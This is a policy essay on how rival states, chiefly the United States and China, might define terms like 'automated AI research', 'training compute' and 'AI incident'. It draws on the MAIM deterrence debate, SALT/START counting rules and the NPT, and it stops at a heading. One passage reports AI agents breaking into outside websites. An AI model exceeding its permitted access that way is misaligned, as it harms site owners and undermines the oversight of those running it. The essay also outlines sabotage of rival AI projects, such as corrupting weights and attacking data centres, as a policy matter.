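# Shared definitions of dangerous AI activity between rival states

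## What a shared definition does between rivals

A shared definition is a meaning that two states have both accepted for a term, in a treaty, joint statement or other common text. Arms control has long needed such definitions. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers in the 1970s, their negotiators had to agree on what counted as a launcher. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. Analysts and some officials want states to limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development, or to deter rivals from attempting them, but the terms they use, such as "training compute", "frontier model", "automated AI research" and "AI incident", have no single accepted meaning.

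Suppose one state privately warns another not to start "automated AI research" and says it will respond if the work begins. Researchers already define this idea in at least two ways. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and told them it covers AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They also cite Daniel Eth's much narrower definition, which requires a system that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

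Rivals can misunderstand a warning even when neither side lies. If the sender means Eth's definition and the receiver assumes the broad one, the receiver looks at the coding assistants in both sides' laboratories, concludes that both crossed the line some time ago, and takes the warning for a bluff or a pretext. The reverse mistake is worse. If the sender means the broad definition and the receiver assumes Eth's, the receiver keeps using AI agents that run experiments under human direction, sure that this is well within what is permitted, until somebody attacks its data centre.

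The gap is wide because the automation of research arrives gradually. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described roughly the same path, from tools that speed up human programmers, to systems that take over parts of a research project, to systems that run the whole cycle. A definition picks a point on that path. Field and colleagues chose the broad wording to avoid leading their interviewees, but that reason doesn't justify using it in an ultimatum.

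### Deterrence and MAIM

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the other side expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. Arming an ally so that an invasion would probably fail is deterrence by denial, and threatening sanctions that would outweigh the gains of even a successful invasion is deterrence by punishment. A red line is an activity that a state says or implies it will respond to, and it need not be written down. The United States has never spelled out what it would do about Taiwan, but the line is generally understood to be a large-scale attack on the island.

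*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that argues for forestalling the most advanced AI altogether, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: the rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and the deterring state can communicate it clearly. A good definition of the forbidden activity can help meet these three, but not the other four, which concern the threat and the rival's reaction to it.

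The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed it in March 2025. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing alone towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will either lose control of it or keep control of it. Rivals have reason to fear for their survival in both cases, so they will act rather than wait.

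Rivals would instead escalate in steps, beginning with espionage against the developers. They would then move to covert sabotage (corrupting model weights, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often), open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors think the threat is believable because large data centres are hard to protect. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build. They claim that this standoff already exists by default, and that states need only recognize it and keep it stable.

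Critics doubt much of this. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development lacks the clear red lines and visibility that made nuclear deterrence work. The second objection bears on definitions, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) unintentionally strengthen it in a later reply defending MAIM, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it rests on preemption, with rivals disrupting a project when they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. The trigger for nuclear retaliation is hard to mistake, whereas MAIM depends on rivals' judgement of a project that has not yet hurt anyone.

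Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "destabilizing" for AI projects that invite sabotage. In their account, a state can expect to lose its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", but they also want rivals to spare data centres that merely run consumer services. Both sides therefore need some common idea of which projects are destabilizing. MIRI complains that the 2025 paper never draws this line precisely. Hendrycks later gave an example on social media, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He and Khoja repeated it in their essay, while conceding that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across the board) would not shape a rival's expectations. How exact the line must be remains in dispute.

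The rival must also hold the idea beforehand. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that unless decision-makers already believe their project is at risk, the threat does nothing until someone carries it out. It is far from clear that they do believe this. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that nobody knows what states' red lines on AI are, and warns that a perceived gap in capabilities could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. But a Chinese professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that when he raised the idea of runaway AI progress on Chinese social media, people thought it impossible or years away. One professor's impression of social media is thin evidence about a government. Still, a rival that doesn't believe in a danger could easily take a warning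 about it as a cover for something else.

Rival states would still need a shared definition if they stopped threatening each other. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of preventive attack, but two states that promise restraint need to know which activities the promise covers.

### Verification and proxies

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping to their agreement. Methods range from satellite photographs to on-site inspections. Much of what matters about AI happens inside software and company offices, where satellites are of little use. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can credibly threaten to enforce a limit only if it can monitor it, and under this proposal it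 would rely on threats to gain the ability to monitor.

When states can't observe something directly, they measure a proxy, something observable that stands in for it. A shopkeeper who sells alcohol checks the customer's date of birth because he can't check maturity. For AI the usual candidate is compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, which leaves traces in chips, buildings and electricity bills. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to make a model and its scores on standard benchmarks.

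That correlation is strong across many models, but an inspector has to judge a single one. MIRI points out that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after the main training run, through further training and through software that lets the model act as an agent, in ways they do not fully foresee. Two models with the same recorded training compute may therefore differ in the very abilities that worry a rival.

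### Four jobs for one definition

States ask at least four different things of a definition, and drafters get into trouble when they treat them as one.

A shared definition can help a state warn its rival about what will provoke a response. The audience is a handful of leaders and their advisers, who need to grasp the central case quickly and in the same way as the sender. For this purpose, some vagueness about borderline cases may be tolerable if the central case is clear.

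A shared definition used to limit AI activity has to specify what both sides give up. Its exact boundaries matter a great deal because each side will work right up to them. MIRI describes the danger as salami slicing, in which a developer takes small steps towards the forbidden result, none of them big enough to justify a reaction. Limits also have to leave permitted work alone, which is hard because a model trained to excel at programming will probably become better at AI research too, whether or not its makers intended it. A limit on AI research ability would then also restrict the programming tool.

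Inspectors need a definition they can apply to a particular building or training run, with the same result whichever side employs them. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility complies, so that no secrets leak. Someone would still have to define compliance in terms such a system could apply to code and commands.

States also need words for events that look hostile but are not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the analyst Chris Meserole's view that a military AI accident would be exceedingly hard to de-escalate if a rival mistook it for aggression. The danger extends to civilian systems. The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside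 websites. He said that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The same wording can serve some of these purposes and fail at others. Hendrycks and colleagues define "intelligence recursion" as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted kind. The term works well as a warning. They illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace, which a head of government could quickly understand. It also produces few false alarms, since ordinary coding assistants fall well outside it. It works badly as a limit because of the word "fully". A laboratory could keep one employee who approves the machines' plans once a week and truthfully say that a human directs the research. An inspector would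 then have to judge how much that employee contributes, which can't be determined by measuring power use.

Inspectors could apply a compute threshold, at least in principle, and a treaty could state it in one line. But it makes a poor warning, because the number has no plain connection with what the threatening state fears. A large training run can cross the threshold and produce a harmless model, while a method that needs little compute can produce a dangerous one without crossing it.

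Scientists from China and the West wrote a third candidate at a meeting in Beijing, which Field and colleagues quote: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This works as a statement of shared concern, but it is unclear whether a single approval for a month of automated work is "explicit", or whether a program that tunes its own settings "improves itself". Interviewees raised similar problems, and one gave the example of compilers, ordinary programs that optimize other software.

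A forecaster in the study described the general difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. The interviews cannot show how common that opinion is, since only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part and the selection was not random. But the reasoning does not depend on how many researchers share it, and it suggests that states should not expect a single sentence to do all four jobs. They could pair a plain-language statement of what they fear with a countable proxy that inspectors can check, and say openly that the two do not match exactly.

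### From parallel texts to a standing body

How firmly a shared definition holds depends on the form in which states record it. The main forms are listed below, from least to most binding.

| Form | What the two states accept | What happens in a case nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel definitions | Nothing in common; each publishes its own meaning | Each side applies its own reading |
| Joint glossary | One written meaning for each term, with no promise about conduct | Experts may meet again and revise the entry |
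| Political statement | A public commitment that uses the term, without legal force | Leaders explain themselves, or decline to |
| Agreed statement attached to a treaty | A recorded reading of a term in the treaty | Both sides' lawyers argue from the same text |
| Treaty article | The meaning as part of the legal obligation | The parties amend the article or dispute it |
| Standing body that rules on cases | A commission's authority to interpret the term | The commission decides |

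The United States and China are currently near the top of this table, at its weak end. In September 2026 the White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents" (SI, for "super intelligence", is President Trump's preferred name for AI) and the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents", as ChinaTechNews recorded in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The similar wording does not yet amount to matching definitions. The table omits some understandings, such as the two presidents' November agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions, which VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* appeared in no written statement after the talks. Political statements are more common. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces current efforts to set thresholds for intolerable AI risks to a ministerial statement that 27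 countries and the European Union signed at a summit in Seoul.

An agreed statement carries more legal weight than a political one because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of agreements that all the parties made in connection with it. China has joined the convention. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though it accepts most of the convention's rules on interpretation as customary law.

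Although a standing body is at the strong end, it binds states only if they let it decide against them, and rivals rarely do. The Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under their 1972 treaty on missile defences, could discuss any doubtful case but could settle one only when both delegations agreed. A body like that is well suited to keeping a definition up to date, but it cannot rule against a state that objects.

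How binding a text is also differs from how clearly it defines its terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 binds nearly every state but never defines "nuclear weapon", while a glossary may define its terms carefully and oblige nobody to do anything. Less binding forms suit warnings, which governments can issue and correct quickly. Inspections need a much more binding form, because no government admits foreigners to its data centres on the basis of a glossary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a version of this when they write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty and that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

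### Two states and four terms

The United States and China are the main case because a definition that leaves out either of them would miss much of the activity that matters. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race among leading AI powers, particularly these two, will intensify, and the MAIM literature mostly assumes that they are both the threatening and the threatened party. They are also a usefully hard case because they have different legal systems and languages, and little of the shared arms control practice that Washington and Moscow built up over decades.

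The choice of terms follows from these jobs, though the match is loose. Automated AI research is the activity that MAIM's defenders most want to deter, so it is the most likely subject of a warning. Training compute is the proxy that inspectors could most plausibly count. The definition of "frontier model" determines which systems, and so which companies, a limit covers, and the definition of "AI incident" determines when one government must notify the other. The terms also depend on one another. Some definitions of a frontier model begin with a quantity of training compute, for instance, so two states that disagree about what to include in the compute total will also disagree about which models their agreement covers.

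## Counting rules in the SALT and START treaties

American and Soviet negotiators had to limit nuclear warheads that they could not see. Each government feared the number of warheads the other could deliver, and from about 1970 that number was no longer the same as the number of missiles, because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to its own target. They called these warheads multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. Satellites could photograph a missile silo but could not show whether the missile inside carried one warhead or ten, and in the 1970s neither government would let foreign inspectors open its missiles.

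The negotiators therefore counted launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that fire the missiles. They wrote rules that set how much each visible object counts towards a limit, whatever it actually holds. These counting rules developed over four agreements. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I (1972) and SALT II (1979), and START I (1991) and New START (2010) followed.

### The undefined heavy missile of SALT I

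SALT I included an interim agreement on offensive missiles, which the *SALT I Text* reproduces along with statements from the talks. The agreement barred both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Because a state can put larger missiles in its existing silos, and larger missiles can carry more warheads, the parties also promised not to convert launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but they did not define either word.

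On 26 May 1972, the day of signing, the American delegation recorded its regret that the Soviet side would not agree on a common definition of a heavy ICBM. It then announced that the United States would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then operational on either side. This unilateral statement created no obligation because the Soviet delegation had not accepted it.

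On the same day, the two delegations quite easily settled on a shared definition of another vague term. They had agreed not to increase the dimensions of silos "significantly" when modernizing them. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, stated that this meant an increase of no more than 10–15 percent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. The American statement on heavy missiles also used "significantly," but it gave no figure and the Soviets did not agree to it.

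The lack of an agreed definition of a heavy missile led to a dispute within a few years. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace many of its SS-11s, which had been the largest missiles classed as light in 1972, with the SS-19. The new missile was much bigger and carried six warheads, but it fitted into rebuilt SS-11 silos. It was heavy by the American definition, and critics in Washington accused the Soviet Union of cheating. But the Soviet government had rejected that definition before it signed, probably because its designers were already developing the larger missiles.

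The rule on silos was little help because the parties had not settled whether a silo could grow by 15 percent in one dimension or in both. A silo that is 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 52 percent more volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52), which leaves room for a very different missile.

### How SALT II closed the gap

*SALT II* (1979) defined heavy ICBMs by comparison with existing missiles. An ICBM was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed on the date of signature. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight of its payload, which includes the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and the decoys and other devices that help them get past defences.

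This definition would be circular if the two sides disagreed about which missiles were light, so they attached a list that gave the Soviet and American names for each MIRVed missile and described the land-based ones as light or heavy. The list identified the Soviet RS-18, which the Americans called the SS-19, as the heaviest light ICBM.

This was a concession by the United States, because the SS-19, which it would have called heavy in 1972, became the upper limit of the light class. In return, any larger missile now counted as heavy, whoever built it, and nobody had to argue about what "significantly" meant.

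SALT II also replaced other vague terms with figures. Modernization could no longer increase a silo's volume by more than 32 percent. The treaty also capped each dimension at the increase that would reach this limit by itself, which was about 15 percent for diameter (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32) and 32 percent for depth. A "significant increase" in the number of test launchers now meant 15 percent or more. In 1972, an ICBM had been defined as a missile that could fly farther than the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. SALT II kept that wording and added the distance, 5,500 kilometres.

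### Counting by type

SALT II also limited MIRVed missiles separately, which SALT I had not done. This was awkward to check, because the Soviet Union had tested some missile types both with a single warhead and with several. The parties dealt with it in three steps:

1. A missile type counts as MIRVed if its owner has ever flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the owner has also tested it with only one.
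2. A launcher that contains or launches such a missile counts as a launcher developed and tested for MIRVed missiles.
3. Every other launcher of that type then counts as well, except launchers used only for tests and training.

The rule is based on flight tests because no military relies on a missile that has never flown, and each side could watch the other's tests. The official American history that introduces the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* describes the monitoring of telemetry, the radio signals that carry data from a missile in flight. The parties agreed not to encrypt these signals where doing so would impede verification.

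Suppose a state has 100 launchers of one type and has tested that type with a six-warhead missile. It puts this missile in 60 of the launchers and a single-warhead missile in the other 40. An accurate count of MIRV launchers would be 60, but under the type rule the state must count all 100. The launchers hold 400 warheads (60 × 6 + 40 × 1), and the state could raise this to 600 without changing the MIRV launcher count.

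The rule therefore overstates the number of MIRV launchers by 40. It also gives the state no credit for restraint, so the state has little reason to leave single-warhead missiles in those launchers. In return, the rival can be more certain of the count, because it needs to establish only that the launchers are of the same type, which photographs can show. Secretly swapping missiles between silos does not change the count. The rule also errs on the side of caution, because it may count a single-warhead launcher as a MIRV launcher but will not miss a real one, as long as nobody deploys MIRVs without testing them.

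The United States and the Soviet Union disputed how to count launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Soviet Ukraine, where silos for the single-warhead SS-11 stood near silos for the MIRVed SS-19 and the two looked alike on American photographs. The Soviet side eventually accepted a sentence that put every ICBM launcher in both areas under the MIRV limit. The parties also agreed that any launchers later built or converted for MIRVed missiles must look different from the outside.

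The type rule also requires an agreed meaning of "type". SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, so the drafters had to decide when an altered missile became a new one. They agreed that it did if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight changed by more than five percent, or if the number of stages or the kind of propellant changed. (They allowed some exceptions, for example for a missile that became lighter because it carried fewer warheads.)

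The parties banned one missile outright because no visible feature would have been enough to distinguish it from another. The Soviet SS-16, an ICBM, appeared to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit. American officials expected great difficulty in telling the two apart once both were deployed. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, or to make its third stage.

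Once the counting rules were settled, the treaty could state its limits as four numbers. The table lists them beside the totals calculated from the declarations of 18 June 1979, which accompany the text of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979).

| What counts towards the limit | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
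| MIRV launchers, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRV launchers on land and at sea | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRV launchers on land | 820 | 550 | 608 |

To reach the limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 and the United States 33. Neither side had reached the MIRV ceilings, which limited launchers rather than warheads, so the number of warheads could keep growing.

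### Bombers and cruise missiles

Bombers were harder to define than silos, because the same airframe can carry bombs, fuel or equipment for hunting submarines. SALT II first listed the heavy bombers by name: the B-52 and B-1 on the American side and the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev on the Soviet side. A general clause covered future aircraft that could do the same job as well or better, and left the criteria to the joint Standing Consultative Commission.

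The list included some aircraft that were no longer bombers. The parties exempted an aircraft of a listed type if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites, such as missing bomb-bay doors, that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's work. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchevs in use as tankers and promised to give them such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The parties also exempted the Soviet Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to the Tupolev-95, by declaring it a different type.

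The test was looser for existing bombers with long-range cruise missiles. They had to look different from other bombers of the same type, but the difference did not have to affect what they could do. American engineers later gave the B-52s that carried cruise missiles a curved fairing where the wing meets the body, so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

The parties set the threshold for cruise missiles at a range of 600 kilometres. They defined range as the greatest distance a missile could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, measured along the Earth's surface. If a missile flew farther than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of its type counted as exceeding the threshold. A bomber equipped for such missiles counted towards the 1,320 limit. The drafters also limited each side to an average of 28 such missiles per bomber, and a maximum of 20 on any bomber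 of an existing type.

### The Backfire bomber

The Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, did not fit these categories. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study Croker wrote as a US Air Force colonel in 1979–80, traces the argument over it. The Backfire had two engines and was nearly two-thirds as heavy as the B-1. American analysts initially estimated its maximum range at 4,775–5,200 nautical miles (roughly 8,800–9,600 kilometres), but the first version fell short of that, and its designers had to improve it. Later studies concluded that a Backfire could just about attack the United States without refuelling if it flew high, went one way and landed in another country. The CIA estimated a much shorter range than the Defense Intelligence Agency did.

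The Backfire also had a probe for refuelling in the air, which could have extended its range from marginal to comfortable. The initial American estimates nevertheless assumed no refuelling. American bombers depended heavily on it, and Washington wanted to keep its tanker aircraft out of the talks.

In 1975 a working group in Geneva tried to write a general definition of "heavy bomber". The debate became so bitter that by May the head of the American delegation ordered his side to stop. The disagreement was about what made a bomber heavy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to count the Soviet Backfire as heavy because it could reach the United States. The State Department considered the aircraft's purpose. Its main targets were in Europe and at sea, and the Soviet Union had divided the fleet about equally between its long-range air force and its navy.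 According to Croker, officials in the Defense Department's task force on the talks thought the Backfire was "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber."

The American government eventually left the Backfire out, mostly for reasons that had little to do with its range. Counting the aircraft would have forced the Soviet Union to scrap other weapons to stay under the ceiling, and few American officials expected it to agree. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had also given two American administrations his word that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber. American officials feared that if they insisted, the Soviet side would demand that American aircraft based in Europe count too. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, cared much more about protecting the American cruise missile program than about counting the Backfire.

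The United States received a promise about the Backfire bomber instead of a definition. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber. The Soviet side promised not to enable it to strike American territory, either by increasing its radius of action or by refuelling it in flight, and not to increase its production rate. Carter wanted a figure for that rate. According to Croker, the Soviet foreign minister refused to confirm one, and the two sides argued until the next day, when Brezhnev agreed that the rate was 30 a year.

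Critics in the Senate attacked the statement on two grounds. The draft report of the Armed Services Committee objected that the Soviet side had promised not to give the Backfire a capability it already had. Members of the Foreign Relations Committee worried about the statement's legal force because they had only an English text without a Russian signature, and the committee wanted the Soviet Union to agree explicitly that the assurances were binding. Carter had also told Brezhnev that significantly improving the bomber's range or payload would be inconsistent with the promise. The Soviet side replied that unilateral American interpretations did not bind it, the same position it had taken on heavy missiles in 1972.

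The limit of 30 Backfire bombers a year was the more useful half of the assurance, because production is easier to estimate than intentions. Still, one senator wondered whether a thirty-first aircraft in a year would be reason enough to abandon the treaty. A separate proposal would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a delivery vehicle and each American FB-111, a smaller bomber, as half of one. Fractions are a sensible way to count weapons that fall between two categories, but the Foreign Relations Committee rejected the idea, which the Soviet Union was very unlikely to accept.

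The Backfire also affected the definition of cruise missiles. American negotiators had wanted to exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads from the 600-kilometre rule. Late in 1978 Carter's advisers realized that this exemption would let the Soviet Union fit long-range missiles to the Backfire and call them conventional, and the United States would be unable to check. Carter gave up the exemption, so the rule covered both conventional and nuclear cruise missiles.

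### Warheads on bombers in START I and New START

SALT II never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, but President Reagan abandoned that policy in 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of violations. The treaty's counting rules were therefore never tested as binding law. START I, which was in force from 1994 to 2009, used many of the same methods, so it is better evidence that they worked.

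START I limited both warheads and delivery vehicles, allowing each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, the American commentary on 124 terms defined in the treaty, explains how the parties counted launchers and missiles whose contents could change. They counted every deployed launcher as holding one missile. A missile removed from its silo still counted as being there until it was replaced or left the base. The parties also assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads.

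START I allowed on-site inspections, so its definitions could rely on differences that satellites might miss. Under SALT II, a satellite had to be able to see the difference between a heavy bomber and an exempt one. Under START I, two items were "distinguishable" if their functional and external differences, taken together, were visible from space or, if that was inconclusive, during an inspection. The owner could choose the distinguishing features, but they had to be meaningful. The parties could also distinguish nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones, which Carter's negotiators had been unable to do.

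Negotiators wrote some of the definitions to exclude particular weapons. Only cruise missiles that a party had tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986 counted as air-launched. American negotiators chose that date because the United States had tested the Tomahawk, a naval missile, from an aircraft before then.

Bombers needed their own warhead rule because they normally stand on the runway without nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would usually give zero. START I counted each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, for up to 150 aircraft, though such a bomber could carry as many as 20. Each Soviet bomber of this kind counted as eight, for up to 180 aircraft, though it could carry as many as 16. Bombers beyond those numbers counted as the full number of missiles they were equipped to carry.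 A heavy bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could hold. These lower counts reflected a common view that bombers are less dangerous than missiles in a surprise attack, because they take hours to arrive and have to get past air defences.

New START simplified this by counting every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. Fifty B-52s with 20 cruise missiles each could deliver 1,000 weapons, but they would have counted as 500 warheads under START I and as 50 under New START.

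For missiles, by contrast, the counting rule became more accurate. New START dropped the assigned numbers and counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, which inspectors could check by choosing a missile and looking at its front end. An accurate count was possible because inspectors could see the warheads. Bombers normally had no nuclear weapons on board to count, so the parties accepted a figure for them that everyone knew was too low.

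New START no longer restrains either country. The two governments extended it in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia said it would keep to the central limits but refused inspections and withheld information about its forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads "by a small number during portions of 2024". The treaty's definition was still exact, but without inspections nobody could apply it with confidence.

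New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. The United States wants a new treaty and has long wanted it to include China. There was still no replacement in October 2026, when the Kremlin called for urgent talks, according to *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, a Vietnamese news report in Tuổi Trẻ. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. That agreement does not limit or define any weapons.

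### Why these definitions could work

The counting rules worked partly because they were skillfully drafted, but also because the negotiators were counting large objects that stayed in place. SALT II prohibited moving fixed ICBM launchers, so a silo photographed one year would be in the same place the next.

There were also few types of MIRVed missile, three American and four Soviet, so SALT II could list them all in a few lines. With so few types, one observed test could settle how hundreds of launchers were counted, which made the type rule possible.

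The weapons that SALT II counted lasted a long time. The B-52 and the Minuteman III, both named in the 1979 treaty, are still in service in 2026. The talks took almost seven years, and if both sides had replaced their arsenals every year, a definition tied to the missiles deployed at signature would have been useless.

Satellites let each side check the other without asking permission. From SALT I onwards, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Each side could also watch the other's flight tests, and a state could not easily acquire a new kind of missile without flight-testing it first.

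The Backfire shared several of these advantages. It was large, visible and slow to build, and both sides knew what it was. The negotiators still could not agree on a definition, because its status depended on its fuel, payload and route and on how its owner chose to use it, which photographs could not show.

AI developers' data centres are a little like missile silos, since they are big, fixed and few, but developers can copy a model in minutes and alter it in days, and a rival has no flight test to watch. The type rule would be especially hard to apply to AI models. American and Soviet drafters could decide that a missile became a new type when its length changed by more than five percent, but there is no accepted measure of how much further training turns one model into another.

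## The undefined "nuclear weapon" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) does not define "nuclear weapon". The United States and the Soviet Union, which would soon argue over the meaning of "heavy missile", wrote it four years before SALT I. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to receive or make them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to bombs. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

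### The one defined term

In Article IX, the drafters did define a nuclear-weapon state, as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. This definition covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

Shaker (2016), whose history of the negotiations first appeared in 1980, traces the earlier attempts to define a nuclear-weapon state. The American draft of August 1965 referred to states with independent power to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft a month later referred to states "possessing" them and gave no date. Britain objected that a state could put off joining until it had built a bomb, and that a state looking after an ally's weapons might count as possessing them. Requiring an explosion before a fixed date avoids both problems. An explosion is also public, though Shaker notes that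 a state could in theory have tested in secret before 1967 and claimed the status later.

The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state uses three terms that the treaty leaves undefined: "nuclear weapon", "other nuclear explosive device" and "manufacture". The omission was deliberate, at least to begin with. In March 1966 the American delegation submitted a draft that listed "nuclear weapons" among its definitions, followed by a blank. The delegation said it was convinced that a definition was needed but that experts could write one later, and nobody did.

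### Tlatelolco's definition and peaceful explosions

Latin American governments defined the term at about the same time in the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (the Treaty of Tlatelolco), which opened for signature in February 1967. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as "any device which is capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and whose characteristics suit it to warlike use. The definition excludes the missile or aircraft that carries the device if the two can be separated.

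Shaker thinks the Treaty of Tlatelolco's drafters adapted its definition of a nuclear weapon from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, with one important change. The American definition depends on the device's principal purpose, while the Latin American one depends on its characteristics. An earlier draft of the treaty included intended military use in the definition, but the negotiators removed it.

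The Treaty of Tlatelolco defines a nuclear weapon, but Latin American states still disagreed about whether the definition covered devices meant for peaceful explosions. Article 18 allows members to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and Brazil declared that this included explosions with devices similar to those in weapons. Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, the treaty's chief architect, disagreed. In his view, a device that could serve as a weapon was a weapon under Article 5 regardless of its owner's intent, so members could not make their own explosives under Article 18 until someone invented one that could not be used in war. The United States read the treaty as Mexico did. The Soviet Union did not sign the treaty's protocol for nuclear powers until 1978, partly because of this dispute.

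The NPT dealt with peaceful nuclear explosions by widening its ban beyond weapons. From August 1967, the American and Soviet drafts forbade non-nuclear states to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". The United States argued that no state could learn to set off a peaceful nuclear explosion without also learning to set off a bomb. Because the ban covered both, negotiators did not have to define the difference between them.

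India and Brazil objected to extending the ban from nuclear weapons to all nuclear explosives. The Indian delegate remarked that Switzerland made no cars but would hardly sign away its right to make them. India never joined the treaty, so it broke no treaty promise when, on 18 May 1974, it exploded a device that it called peaceful. A member without nuclear weapons could not have defended such a test as peaceful, because the treaty bars those members from making any nuclear explosive. The explosion also came more than seven years too late to make India a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX, so India could join only by accepting the obligations of a state without nuclear weapons.

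### Foster's testimony on "manufacture"

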